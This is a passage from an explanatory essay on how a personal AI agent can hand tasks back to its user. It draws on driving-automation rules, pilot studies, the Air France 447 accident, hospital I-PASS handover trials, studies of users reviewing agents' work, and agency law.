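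Regulators have changed the rules several times since. The 2022 amendments listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres. A British proposal from May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would replace the word "override" with "deactivate" in the introduction. A person can interrupt a system for a moment without turning it off, a distinction that Gemini Spark's two Stop buttons also blur. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted Regulation No. 185, which covers automated driving systems in general. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the final changes to it included the requirements for fallback, which is what happens when the system can't continue.

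The word "minimal" matters because a car stopped in a motorway lane is still a hazard. The regulators accept that hazard because a moving car with nobody in control is more dangerous.

### Applying this to a personal agent

These times don't apply to Dana for reasons beyond the gap between seconds and days. In the experiments, the automation had typically been driving for between half a minute and six minutes, so the participants had lost track of the traffic but still knew where they were going and how to drive. They had one task to resume and were already in the driver's seat, whereas Dana has several tasks and may be asleep or on a plane when a request arrives. She is also unlikely to get the practice that made the drivers in San Francisco faster, because she ends her agent's work only once. Taking back one area at a time might give her some practice, much as pilots fly by hand to keep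 their skills.

The variation between people and the skew are more likely to carry over. The reply times assumed for Dana are already skewed. They average two days, but half her replies arrive within 33 hours and one in twenty takes six days or more. The adaptive rule can then set the date for a request. Suppose she needs three days after her first reply to read the correspondence, ask the landlord a question and return the signed copy. If the deadline is Friday evening, an agent that plans for her average reply time should write on the Sunday evening before it. To leave enough time in 95% of cases, the agent should write on Wednesday evening of the previous week, nine days before the deadline.

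Those three days matter at least as much as the reply. Dana's quick "yes, sign" corresponds to the driver's first touch of the brake. Given what Lu and colleagues found about self-ratings, the agent should not rely on her saying that she is up to date. It would learn more by asking what rent she expects to pay.

If the agent writes nine days ahead, Dana may put the message aside because nothing is urgent yet, as some of the texting drivers did. If this happens often, she may start to treat the agent's requests as unimportant. How early is too early for a lease is unknown, and the driving results can't settle it. But an agent could sensibly copy the 30-second condition in the texting experiments, which gave drivers one announcement at the start and a second, more insistent one when ten seconds remained. Dana could get the lease with all its documents on Wednesday and a short reminder on Monday.

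The idea of a safe default also applies to a personal agent, but the agent has no single equivalent of stopping the car. The default for the flight is easy. If Dana does not answer, the subagent should not buy the ticket. The default for the monthly transfer depends on where the money goes. Pausing a payment into savings does little harm, but pausing the rent could put her in arrears. The lease has no neutral option, since she may lose the flat if she doesn't reply, and signing binds her to another term. The agent could ask the landlord for more time, but that only postpones the choice. Dana would therefore have to choose a default for each matter in advance, while the agent can still explain what would happen if nobody acted.

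After asking the driver to take over, a car also keeps driving until the driver responds or the car stops. In a planned handback, an agent could likewise keep watching each matter until Dana has accepted it. She can stop it sooner, just as a driver can override the car. But she may do so before she knows there is a lease to sign, whereas a driver who overrides the car already has both hands on the wheel.

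## Cockpit studies and an accident: awareness and skill after long automation

The drivers in those experiments had given up control for a few minutes at most, and nobody doubted that they could still drive. It is less certain that a person can still do a task after delegating it for months. Airline pilots provide better evidence on this, because they spend most of their careers supervising automation and must still be able to fly without it.

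### What automation leaves to people

The classic account of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which concerns industrial plants. Bainbridge observed that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so the work is harder than normal, and they are out of practice because the automation has been doing the routine part. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

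Operators' physical skill fades, so someone who used to move a process to a new level in a few smooth actions now overshoots and has to correct. Knowledge they seldom use becomes harder to recall. They also lack a current picture of the process. That picture consists of predictions and decisions as much as readings, and even an expert needs time to build it. Bainbridge mentions that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

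Dana could do the same by following her agent's work for a week or two before she takes over, but watching may teach her little. Plant operators were classically made to keep a log so that they would stay attentive, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. A controller may correct for a slow drift, so the operator sees nothing unusual until the controller can no longer compensate. Suppose Dana's bills have outgrown her income and the agent covers the gap from her savings every month. Each payment goes through, so her records show no problem. In the first month after the handback, a payment bounces. A correction of this kind belongs in the handover brief even if it has never caused trouble.

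Bainbridge argued from examples and earlier studies and did not measure takeovers herself. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* later looked for the same problems in three fields where technology plays a critical role. It found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Case studies like these show that the problems still occur, but not how often they occur or how much harm they do.

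### The dispute over degrees of automation

If Bainbridge is right, the more automation does for people, the worse they should cope when it fails. A 2014 meta-analysis tested this by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given stage of the work or reached a later stage, such as recommending a treatment as well as diagnosing the illness.

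For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then measured how far the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when they match, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. While the automation worked, tau averaged 0.51, so people generally performed better with more automation. When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, tau averaged −0.34. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased, with an average tau of −0.29.

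The loss was greatest in experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses what to do. Tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90 in that comparison, although the figure appears to rest on only two experiments. If the pattern holds for personal agents, Dana would find it easier to take back responsibility for her lease if her agent had only summarised the terms than if it had decided to accept the renewal.

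Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the pattern applies to complex work. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. They compare these four with their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full simulator of a plant's control room. With more automation, routine performance was better in one of the five experiments, worse in another, and no different in the other three. In the nuclear simulator, operators with more automation had better situation awareness.

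This is a serious objection to the claim about routine work and awareness, but it provides little evidence about takeovers. Only one of the five experiments measured how people performed after the automation failed. It studied air traffic controllers and found no effect. So the predicted loss has hardly been tested among professionals. The meta-analysis found that using experts did not change its results, but its sample included so few experts that it could easily have missed a difference.

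Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether "degree of automation" is a useful idea. They cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had written fixed levels of automation into their policies and later dropped them. Pilots switch automatic systems on and off independently, so the combinations do not fall on a single scale. The same is true of a personal agent that is allowed to read all of Dana's mail, move her meetings without asking, and prepare payments that only she can release. She would learn very little from its overall degree of automation about which of her affairs will be hard to resume.

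### What sixteen airline pilots had kept

Researchers can study lost ability more directly by switching off automation that people have relied on for years. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) did this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* with 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (abandoned landings) in a NASA simulator. A second pilot carried out tasks on request but offered no advice and did not point out mistakes.

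The first test covered reading the instruments and moving the controls, which the researchers call hand-eye skills. Only two of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic aids off, yet the group flew reasonably well without them. During arrivals, the pilots went off course in one of 48 assignments, and the differences in speed and altitude errors between flying with and without automation were not statistically significant.

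During missed approaches, pilots strayed more than 10 knots from their assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases when they steered by hand but kept the automatic throttle and the display that shows where to steer. Without those aids, they strayed that far in 2 of 32. The reason is uncertain, but the result may matter for partial handbacks, since taking back half of a task may not always be easier than taking back all of it.

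For the second test, Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg automatically. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons instead, which all had learned thoroughly but no longer practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the equipment correctly, and 15 reached the beacon, so they had not forgotten how to use it. But only one got through the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Four pilots failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had just read from the chart and said aloud. Seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading.

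The pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. They had a similar problem when instruments failed. The researchers disabled the fault warnings and introduced faults in the altimeter, the heading indicator and, finally, all the airspeed readings. Every pilot noticed a problem with the altitude readings, but five did not compare the faulty altimeter with the working ones, and all five drifted from their assigned altitude. With the false airspeed, 15 of 16 slowed until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots solved the problem after at most two stall warnings, while the others had between four and thirteen.

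About every two minutes, the pilots also reported whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow the automation's work keep their skills better. That is plausible, but the direction of causation is uncertain, since pilots who were already less proficient may also have been less attentive. The experiment also had no comparison group of similar pilots who had spent their careers without automation, so it cannot show how much automation contributed to the difficulty.

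An older experiment is closer to Dana's timescale. In 1971, as Casner and colleagues describe, researchers trained pilots to proficiency, had them stop flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of steps and recognising abnormal situations. Both experiments found this same split, although these pilots had not flown at all and those in the other experiment had spent years supervising automation.

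This suggests that Dana will find it easier to fill in the insurance form than to notice that a claim is due and work out what has to happen before it, a habit she may have lost. Personal agents take over this part of the work, as in OpenAI's example of the tester whose dot found an invoice he had forgotten to send. The comparison with pilots has limits, since Dana has no checkride-standard training to lose and can take her time looking things up.

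When the flight management computer calculates where to begin a descent, an airline crew is supposed to check it with a rough calculation of their own. Dana could do the same by writing down what she thinks is due next month before she opens the agent's list. Each difference would show either something she had lost track of or something the agent had missed. This would also give her more practice at the skill she will need than approving the agent's list does.

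### Taking a task by choice or having it assigned

Preparation also depends on who decides that control should move. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* with 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flying hours. The aviators did four jobs at once on a desktop simulator: responding to lights, retuning a radio when they heard their callsign, keeping a moving circle on a target with a joystick, and balancing fuel between tanks. Software could take over any of these jobs and did it about as well as a novice.

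A computer model estimated the aviator's workload from the combination of jobs under way. The software proposed taking over a job when the estimate rose too high and giving one back when it fell too low. With voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour and the aviator decided whether to press it. With forced handoffs, the software moved the job itself. The researchers also showed or hid a panel with the estimated workload and the thresholds behind the software's decisions. Each aviator worked for ten minutes under each of the four combinations.

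Now and then the simulator froze and asked questions about perception (the state of the lights, for example), comprehension (such as which jobs had been automated in the previous round) and projection (what would happen next). These are the average scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Handoff and display | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary, panel hidden | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
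| Forced, panel hidden | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Voluntary, panel shown | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Forced, panel shown | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Comprehension was clearly better with voluntary handoffs. Vogl and colleagues report an effect size, η² (eta squared), of 0.58. In general, η² is the share of the variation in a result that goes with the factor under study. In this experiment it follows from the test statistic $F$, which compares the average effect with how much the effect differed from one aviator to another:

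$$\eta^2=\frac{F}{F+23}=\frac{31.75}{31.75+23}=0.58$$

The 23 is the number of aviators minus one. The value of 0.58 means the effect was large relative to the differences between people, not that comprehension improved by 58%. It covers ten measures of awareness together, including eye movements and self-ratings. For comprehension alone, the value was 0.63, and the average comprehension score rose from about 0.64 to 0.84.

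Some of that gain may come from the question itself, since an aviator who has pressed the switch for the radio is likely to remember that the radio was automated. Dana would also have an easier time if she could remember which of her affairs the agent was running, but this comprehension is limited and would not tell her what the landlord expects. Perception, by contrast, was somewhat better with forced handoffs, perhaps because aviators who had no decision to make could spend more time looking at the instruments.

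The scores also combine handoffs from pilot to software with handoffs back to the pilot. The experiment therefore supports giving people a say in transfers of control generally, but it does not show the effect specifically when a person gets work back. The software never held a job for longer than ten minutes.

Vogl and colleagues' other main conclusion is that the extra panel raised workload (η² = 0.35), and they recommend hiding such information during demanding phases of flight. Their own averages make this conclusion hard to accept. The two individual measures that differed significantly were multitasking efficiency and the score for monitoring the lights, and both look better with the panel shown. Multitasking efficiency was 0.76 and 0.83 with the panel and 0.62 and 0.64 without it. The aviators' ratings of their workload barely changed. Vogl and colleagues also write in their summary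 that projection was better with the panels hidden, but their table shows the reverse. Either the signs of some scores were mixed up or the conclusion is wrong, so the study is a poor reason to keep information from a user.

The result on voluntary handoffs fits the averages better, and the pilots' behaviour supports it. When the software had taken over the fuel task without their agreement, they spent 18% to 33% of their viewing time checking on it, compared with 12% to 14% when they had agreed to the transfer. A personal agent could apply this by offering to hand the lease back to Dana and letting her choose when to take it, as long as it's before the deadline. But it can't always wait for her consent. If a payment provider cuts off the agent's access overnight, she becomes responsible for the payments without having agreed to it.

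### Air France 447

The best-documented example of a forced handover is Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructs the flight from the two recorders recovered from the seabed.

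Three pilots were on board so that each could rest. At about 2:00 a.m. universal time, the captain handed over to the two copilots and went to rest, shortly before the aircraft crossed a belt of tropical storms. The copilot in the right seat was flying with the autopilot on, and the more experienced copilot on the left was monitoring. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, most likely because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds later.

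A warning sounded, and the copilot on the right said "I have the controls". The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he moved his stick to the left and back, which raised the nose. A stall warning sounded briefly. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The airspeed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the monitoring copilot said "we've lost the speeds" and began to read out fault messages.

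The nose was by now 11 degrees up, and the aircraft was climbing fast. The monitoring copilot noticed this and told his colleague several times to descend. The flying copilot lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. After about half a minute, the left-hand display again showed the correct airspeed, which was 223 knots and still dropping. At 45 seconds the monitoring copilot started calling the captain. A second later the stall warning came back and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The flying copilot applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall.

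According to BEA, the autopilot disconnection first alerted the crew, because the change in the speed readings was much less conspicuous. They took over by reflex, as pilots learn to do, without knowing why they had to. The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but the fault screen showed no message about this. The crew saw only consequences, such as the loss of the automatic throttle. They had practised the emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed a few months earlier, but no fault messages had appeared in that session, so what they saw in the air did not resemble what they had learned.

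The stall warning should have made the problem clear, but neither copilot ever mentioned it. In earlier incidents, nearly all crews that heard a stall warning after losing their speed readings had considered it irrelevant. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds, which made the stall warning harder to pick out. The flying copilot may also have believed that the aircraft was going too fast. The display that shows pilots where to steer had disappeared and then come back by itself, at times indicating that he should raise the nose. Later, the stall warning became misleading because it stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots and started again when he lowered the nose, which was the right action.

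The captain returned a minute and a half after the disconnection. The copilots told him that they had lost control and had "tried everything". He had missed the sequence of events, and BEA observes that he would have needed to question them about it but there was no time. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. Someone who returns to a failing situation needs to know what led to it as well as its current state, and the people who know what happened are the least able to explain it calmly.

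The handover before the captain's rest had gone better. The flying copilot briefed his colleague on the turbulence, the temperature that prevented a climb, and the failed data connection with Dakar, while the captain listened. BEA found no gap in the briefing that would have changed what followed. But the captain did not say in front of both copilots who would be in charge. He had implicitly chosen the less experienced one, and once the trouble began, leadership shifted to the other without either of them saying so. He also left no instructions for crossing the storms, although one copilot had raised concerns about them. A handover can therefore describe the present state well and still leave unclear who decides next and what the person leaving would do about the risks ahead.

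The BEA made 41 recommendations to aviation authorities. They cover pilots' initial and recurrent training, the relief of the captain, flight simulators, cockpit display design, flight recorders, and search and rescue.

### What one accident can prove

The accident shows that a qualified crew can take over promptly, announce it correctly, and still lose a flyable aircraft within about a minute. It also shows that a fast first response can be harmful. The flight controls would have kept the aircraft nearly level without any pitch input, so the copilot needed to correct the roll gently and do little else. He did well by the usual measure of takeover time, as do drivers who brake within two seconds.

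The accident does not prove that years of automation had worn away the crew's skill, because they had never fully acquired it. BEA cites a lack of practice in hand-flying at high altitude, and the copilots had practised stalls only at low altitude. The investigators also had to infer what the pilots were thinking from their words and control movements, and they mark many of these inferences as possibilities. A single crash cannot show which cause was decisive. Other crews that had lost their speed readings in cruise had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre either, so that omission alone does not explain the outcome.

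As in the accident, 15 of the 16 pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator test slowed to the stall warning when given false airspeed readings, but 14 of them lowered the nose at the first warning. Continuing to raise the nose, as happened in the accident, was therefore unusual. However, the simulator pilots knew they were being tested and had just dealt with two other instrument faults.

### Who has the controls

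Either pilot can fly the aircraft, so they transfer control through a short spoken exchange in which one announces the transfer and the other acknowledges it. On Air France 447, the pilots did this when the copilot on the right took over from the autopilot. A minute and a half later, the copilot on the left said "controls to the left" and gave his stick priority over the other. His colleague took priority back almost at once without saying anything. Less than a minute before impact, both were moving their sticks at the same time.

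The words matter more in an Airbus because, as BEA notes, one pilot cannot easily see what the other is doing with the sidestick. A user and a personal agent can see even less of what the other is doing, so Dana and her agent could give the landlord contradictory answers about the lease.

An agent could adapt this exchange for each matter it returns. It would tell Dana what she is taking over and what it will stop doing, wait for her to accept, and then confirm that it has stopped. Before confirming, it must also stop anything it has started. For the flight, this means the subagent watching fares has ended and can no longer buy a ticket. If Dana later wants help with the lease again, the agent should wait for her to hand it back in the same way. If it resumed the correspondence because she seemed slow, it would repeat the silent retaking of the stick.

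When the user takes over suddenly, the agent should stop as soon as she says so and settle the details afterwards, because someone trying to prevent a mistake should not have to complete a dialogue first. Even in a planned handover, her acceptance establishes who will act but not whether she understands the situation. On Air France 447, the copilots followed the correct form when they first exchanged control, but neither knew what was wrong with the aircraft.

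## Trials of handover notes and of cues for resuming interrupted work

A hospital handover also has to convey what is going on, unlike the pilots' exchange of controls. At every shift change, a doctor going home passes on patients whose treatment is unfinished. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes the start of the night shift as particularly critical, because one doctor then covers more patients, most of them unfamiliar, with less supervision from senior colleagues. Like that doctor, Dana has to take on open matters she did not follow. Hospitals provide the best evidence on what a handover brief should contain, because researchers have measured what happened to patients after handovers were changed.

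### The I-PASS format

I-PASS is a checklist for handing over a patient, both in writing and in conversation. Its name comes from its five elements:

- Illness severity: how sick the patient is, so that the successor knows whom to worry about first.
- Patient summary: what led to the admission, what has happened since, the current assessment and the plan.
- Action list: what the successor has to do.
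- Situation awareness and contingency plans: what might go wrong, and what to do if it does.
- Synthesis by receiver: the successor sums up the handover aloud, and the departing doctor corrects any mistakes.

Researchers scoring handovers did not count an empty action list. If nothing needed doing, the doctor had to write "nothing to do", and if no problems were likely, the doctor had to state that too. An empty list can mean that nothing remains or that nobody thought about it. If Dana's agent had to write "nothing left to do" under the dentist's bill, it would have to consider whether anything was left, and it might then think of the insurance claim.

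### Errors before and after I-PASS

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested the I-PASS handover format with residents (doctors in specialist training) at nine children's hospitals or departments in the United States and Canada. Each site recorded errors for six months, spent the next six months introducing the format, and then recorded errors again in the same months a year later. A research nurse looked for errors in patient records, incident reports and staff reports. Two physicians then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from.

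Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 incidents per 100 admissions. The handover conversations still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

Handovers improved at all nine sites, but errors fell significantly at only six. Two sites started with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions, and without them the combined rate would have fallen by only about 13%. Medication errors, which made up nearly half of all errors at the start, barely changed.

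It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the format. The residents had a two-hour workshop, a role-playing session and a computer course. Senior doctors watched their handovers and gave feedback, and the hospitals ran a campaign with posters and a logo. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, attributes the improvement to very high engagement among the residents. No site received the format or the training alone, so Starmer and colleagues could not determine which parts mattered most.

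They point out that harm the doctors could not have prevented stayed about the same, at 3.0 and 2.8 incidents per 100 admissions. This makes it less likely that the patients were healthier in the second period or that the nurses recorded less harm of every kind. But doctors who had become more careful in general would have produced the same pattern, so the result doesn't answer the objection about training and attention.

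A larger study followed at 32 hospitals, including adult and non-university hospitals. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector, O'Toole and colleagues, 2022) found that the share of spoken handovers with all five elements rose from 20% to 66%, and the share with a good spoken summary by the receiver rose from 31% to 83%. Major and minor harm related to handovers both fell by about 47%, according to Patient Safety Solutions. The effect was larger than in the first study, but the measurement was weaker. Residents reported the harm themselves, and outside teams coached the hospitals throughout, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022).

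One surgical department found better handovers but no measurable benefit for patients. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, 60% of the staff who answered a survey thought the I-PASS programme had reduced errors and near misses. But rates of readmission, infection, blood clots and delirium did not differ significantly between the 1,012 patients admitted before the programme and the 972 admitted afterwards. Those outcomes depend on much besides handovers, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but the staff's impression is not evidence that patients were safer.

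The trials therefore support I-PASS as a package that includes training and supervision, but they don't show that any one element works alone. Dana won't have attended a workshop, and nobody will observe her. If the agent just sends her a well-structured note, she gets only part of what the hospitals tested. She won't know that she is supposed to summarize the note, so the agent has to ask her to.

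### Notes drafted by language models

Doctors wrote the notes in the I-PASS trials, whereas a personal agent would write its own. Hospitals have begun to test notes written by language models. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2, a small open model from 2023, to write notes for patients moving from an emergency department in New York to a ward. Three emergency physicians each rated the model's note and the doctor's original note for the same 50 patients.

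| | Model's notes | Doctors' notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usefulness (out of 5) | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Completeness (out of 5) | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Correctness (out of 5) | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Overall safety (out of 5) | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Ratings with a serious risk from omissions | 13 | 0 |
| Ratings with a serious risk from faulty logic | 11 | 0 |

"Serious risk" means the second-worst score on the safety scale. The raters never gave the worst score, which meant a threat to life. They found few invented facts and judged them to carry little or no risk. Omissions and bad reasoning were more dangerous. An omission is also harder to catch, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

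These scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Llama 2 could take in only about 3,000 words at once, so other software had to select which parts of the record it received. The raters had also helped to prepare the training data, which may have made them more lenient or more alert to the model's faults. The finding about automatic scoring is more likely to hold for newer models. Measures that compare a note's wording with a reference text ranked the model's notes well above the doctors', but the physicians who read the notes preferred the doctors'. The model had an advantage on these measures because it had learned from reference texts of the same kind. A company that checked its agent's briefs only with such measures could overrate them.

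Omissions were less of a problem in a 2025 test of summaries covering a whole hospital stay. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, senior physicians compared edited drafts from a model with edited summaries by physicians. They rated the model's summaries as clearly more complete and the physicians' as somewhat freer of invented details, although they saw no difference in invented details in 129 of 200 comparisons.

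Both versions in that test had gone through an editor. A doctor who knows the patient can notice that a draft leaves out an allergy. Dana is the only person available to edit her agent's brief, but she is reading it because she doesn't know what happened. If each statement links to the email or receipt behind it, she can check what the brief includes, but the links won't show her what the agent left out.

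### Cues for resuming one's own work

Dana started some of the open matters herself, and a reminder may be enough for those. The memory-for-goals theory, by the psychologists Altmann and Trafton, is the usual account of how people resume interrupted tasks. It holds that a goal someone has set aside fades from memory unless something in their surroundings cues it. People retrieve the goal sooner when the cue is stronger and more accessible. A good cue therefore has to be connected to the goal and present when the person returns.

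Programmers are slow to resume editing when the cues are poor. *Omo* (Hapuarachchi and Edwards, 2026) cites Parnin and Rugaber's analysis of 10,000 recorded programming sessions, in which programmers rarely started editing within a minute of returning. They usually moved around the code first, looking for what they had been doing.

People may not need a cue after a very short break. *Souffleur* (2026) tested a display that people could glance at to resume an interrupted voice conversation with an agent. Participants took a median of 3.3 seconds to resume with the display and 2.9 seconds with an ordinary chat window, and several said they had simply remembered where they stopped.

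Momeni and Hoeber (2026) tested a harder case, a week-long break, in *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring*. They asked 36 computer science students to research security problems in internet routing, a subject the students had not studied. After 15 minutes of searching and organising, half the students had their own notes and half had summaries written by a language model, which they could correct. The students came back a week later, continued the research, and wrote down what they had learned while their material was still on the screen.

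| | Own notes | Model's summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time from opening the material to the first new search | 1 min 35 s | 55 s |
| Correct concepts in the final text | 8.1 | 10.6 |
| Connections between concepts | 4.5 | 2.7 |

The students with summaries started sooner and covered more, but they connected the ideas less and were less certain of what they knew. They also had to correct about two factual errors each in the second session. The comparison was somewhat unfair to note-taking, because students had only five minutes in the first session to organise their material, and writing notes takes longer than receiving a summary.

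For Dana, seeing how the items connect may matter more than speed. Even if an agent's summary correctly lists the monthly transfer and the flight, she may not notice that her account can't cover both in the same week. This is a reason for her to write a few lines of her own after reading the brief, even though the agent could write them faster.

### Catching up on an agent's work

In the memory-for-goals account, a cue can bring back only a goal that the person once had. Dana never thought about filing a dental claim, so the word "claim" reminds her of nothing. The brief has to explain such matters from the beginning, as a doctor would describe a patient to a colleague who has never met them.

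Starting the work with a prompt doesn't reliably fill this gap. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers write one short program themselves and produce another with a chatbot, then planted errors in both. On average, participants found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written themselves, and worked 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. All this happened within one session, so the difference appeared before participants had time to forget the code.

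Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, looked more directly at what a returning user should see. They ran three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a technology company. In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and had the agent's full log of steps and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one, and only three of the users noticed. Participants found the log long and repetitive.

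In the second study, participants imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was right. They saw one of three summaries, with the full log still available. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. The list also took the longest to use. Each format came with different tasks, so the percentages may partly reflect how hard the tasks were. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's steps looked reasonable.

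The third study compared the full log with a version that added requirements, assumptions and links to the relevant steps, using the same tasks for both. Participants judged about as many answers correctly with the additions (37 of 48) as without them (35 of 48). They found errors about 40 seconds sooner with the additions, although with so few people this could be chance. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the additions and 3.6 without. A row of green check marks may have reassured them, even where the agent had ticked a requirement by mistake.

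Making work easier to follow doesn't necessarily make it easier to correct. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 16 developers a dashboard with logs and summaries of several coding agents working at the same time. The developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and found it easier to recover each task's context, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent.

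The longest absence in these studies was one week, in Momeni and Hoeber's experiment, where students returned to their own research. In the studies of agents' work, people were away for minutes or only imagined having been away. None of them tested an agent that questions the returning user.

### A brief for Dana

I-PASS has the strongest evidence, so it is the best starting point for Dana's brief. This version is for a planned handback and comes to fewer than 150 words:

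| Element | Text of the brief | What the line is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | Lease first: your signature is due Friday. Next comes the transfer on the 1st. | Shows her where to start |
| Summary | Lease renewal accepted by email, assuming you want to stay. Dentist paid; don't pay again. Monthly transfer runs as a standing order at your bank. Fare watch can buy your flight below $400 until you accept this handover. | Tells her what has happened, what she must not repeat, and what the agent assumed |
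| Actions | Sign the lease on paper; the landlord refuses e-signatures. File the dental claim. Keep or cancel the transfer. Buy the flight or drop it. | Lists the open obligations |
| Contingencies | Moving out? Call the landlord before signing; he has the acceptance. Changing banks? Cancel the standing order first. | Prepares her for a change of plan |
| Synthesis | Close this note and reply: what is due, what is already paid, and what happens if you do nothing? | Checks her understanding while the agent can still answer |

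Two details go beyond I-PASS. One is the assumption that Dana wants to stay, included because participants in the browser studies valued lists of assumptions and sometimes used them to find errors. The other is the remark about e-signatures, which follows a developer's practice described on slhck.info. He has his coding agents end each handover note with "undocumented gotchas", such as constraints and dead ends recorded nowhere else, and uses the notes to resume work after two or three days. This is one person's experience, but the remark adds only one short sentence to the note.

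Four matters fit into one brief. If Dana had 40, the agent would do better to follow the hospitals and give each matter its own entry, with the most urgent first. At the residents' pace of two and a half minutes each, all 40 would take an hour and 40 minutes, so she would probably want to spread them over several days.

The last line asks for the receiver's summary, or read-back. It tells Dana to close the brief first, because she could otherwise copy the answers without taking them in. Hapuarachchi and Edwards are planning a study with a useful standard for judging her reply. A person returning to an agent's work must state the original goal, explain what changed, and give a sensible next instruction. A quick return with a wrong instruction counts as a failure. If Dana replies that the dentist is dealt with, she has understood the payment but missed the claim, and the agent can correct her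 at once.

A read-back can catch Dana's misreading of the brief but not errors in the brief itself. If the agent never recorded that her insurance covers the treatment, the claim will be missing from both the brief and her summary, so comparing them won't reveal the omission. She is more likely to notice it if she lists what she expects to be due before opening the brief.

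## How the law ends an agent's authority and settles what is left open

Dana's brief includes a warning that the landlord has an email accepting the renewal. Whether she can still back out is a legal question that no handover note can settle. People have long acted through representatives, and courts have had to decide when a representative's power ends, who bears the loss if someone relies on that power after it has ended, and what the representative must give back. Lawyers use the term "principal" for the person an agent acts for.

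Court decisions are a different kind of evidence from hospital trials. They show fairly reliably who pays when a return of control goes wrong, but not how often that happens or how well people manage their affairs afterwards, because courts hear only the disputes that somebody thought worth a lawsuit.

### Is a personal agent an agent in law?

The standard summary of the American rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published in 2006. It is not a statute, but US courts often follow it. Under the *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when two persons agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. Software is not a person, and a comment on § 1.04 adds that computer programs are, "at present", only "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

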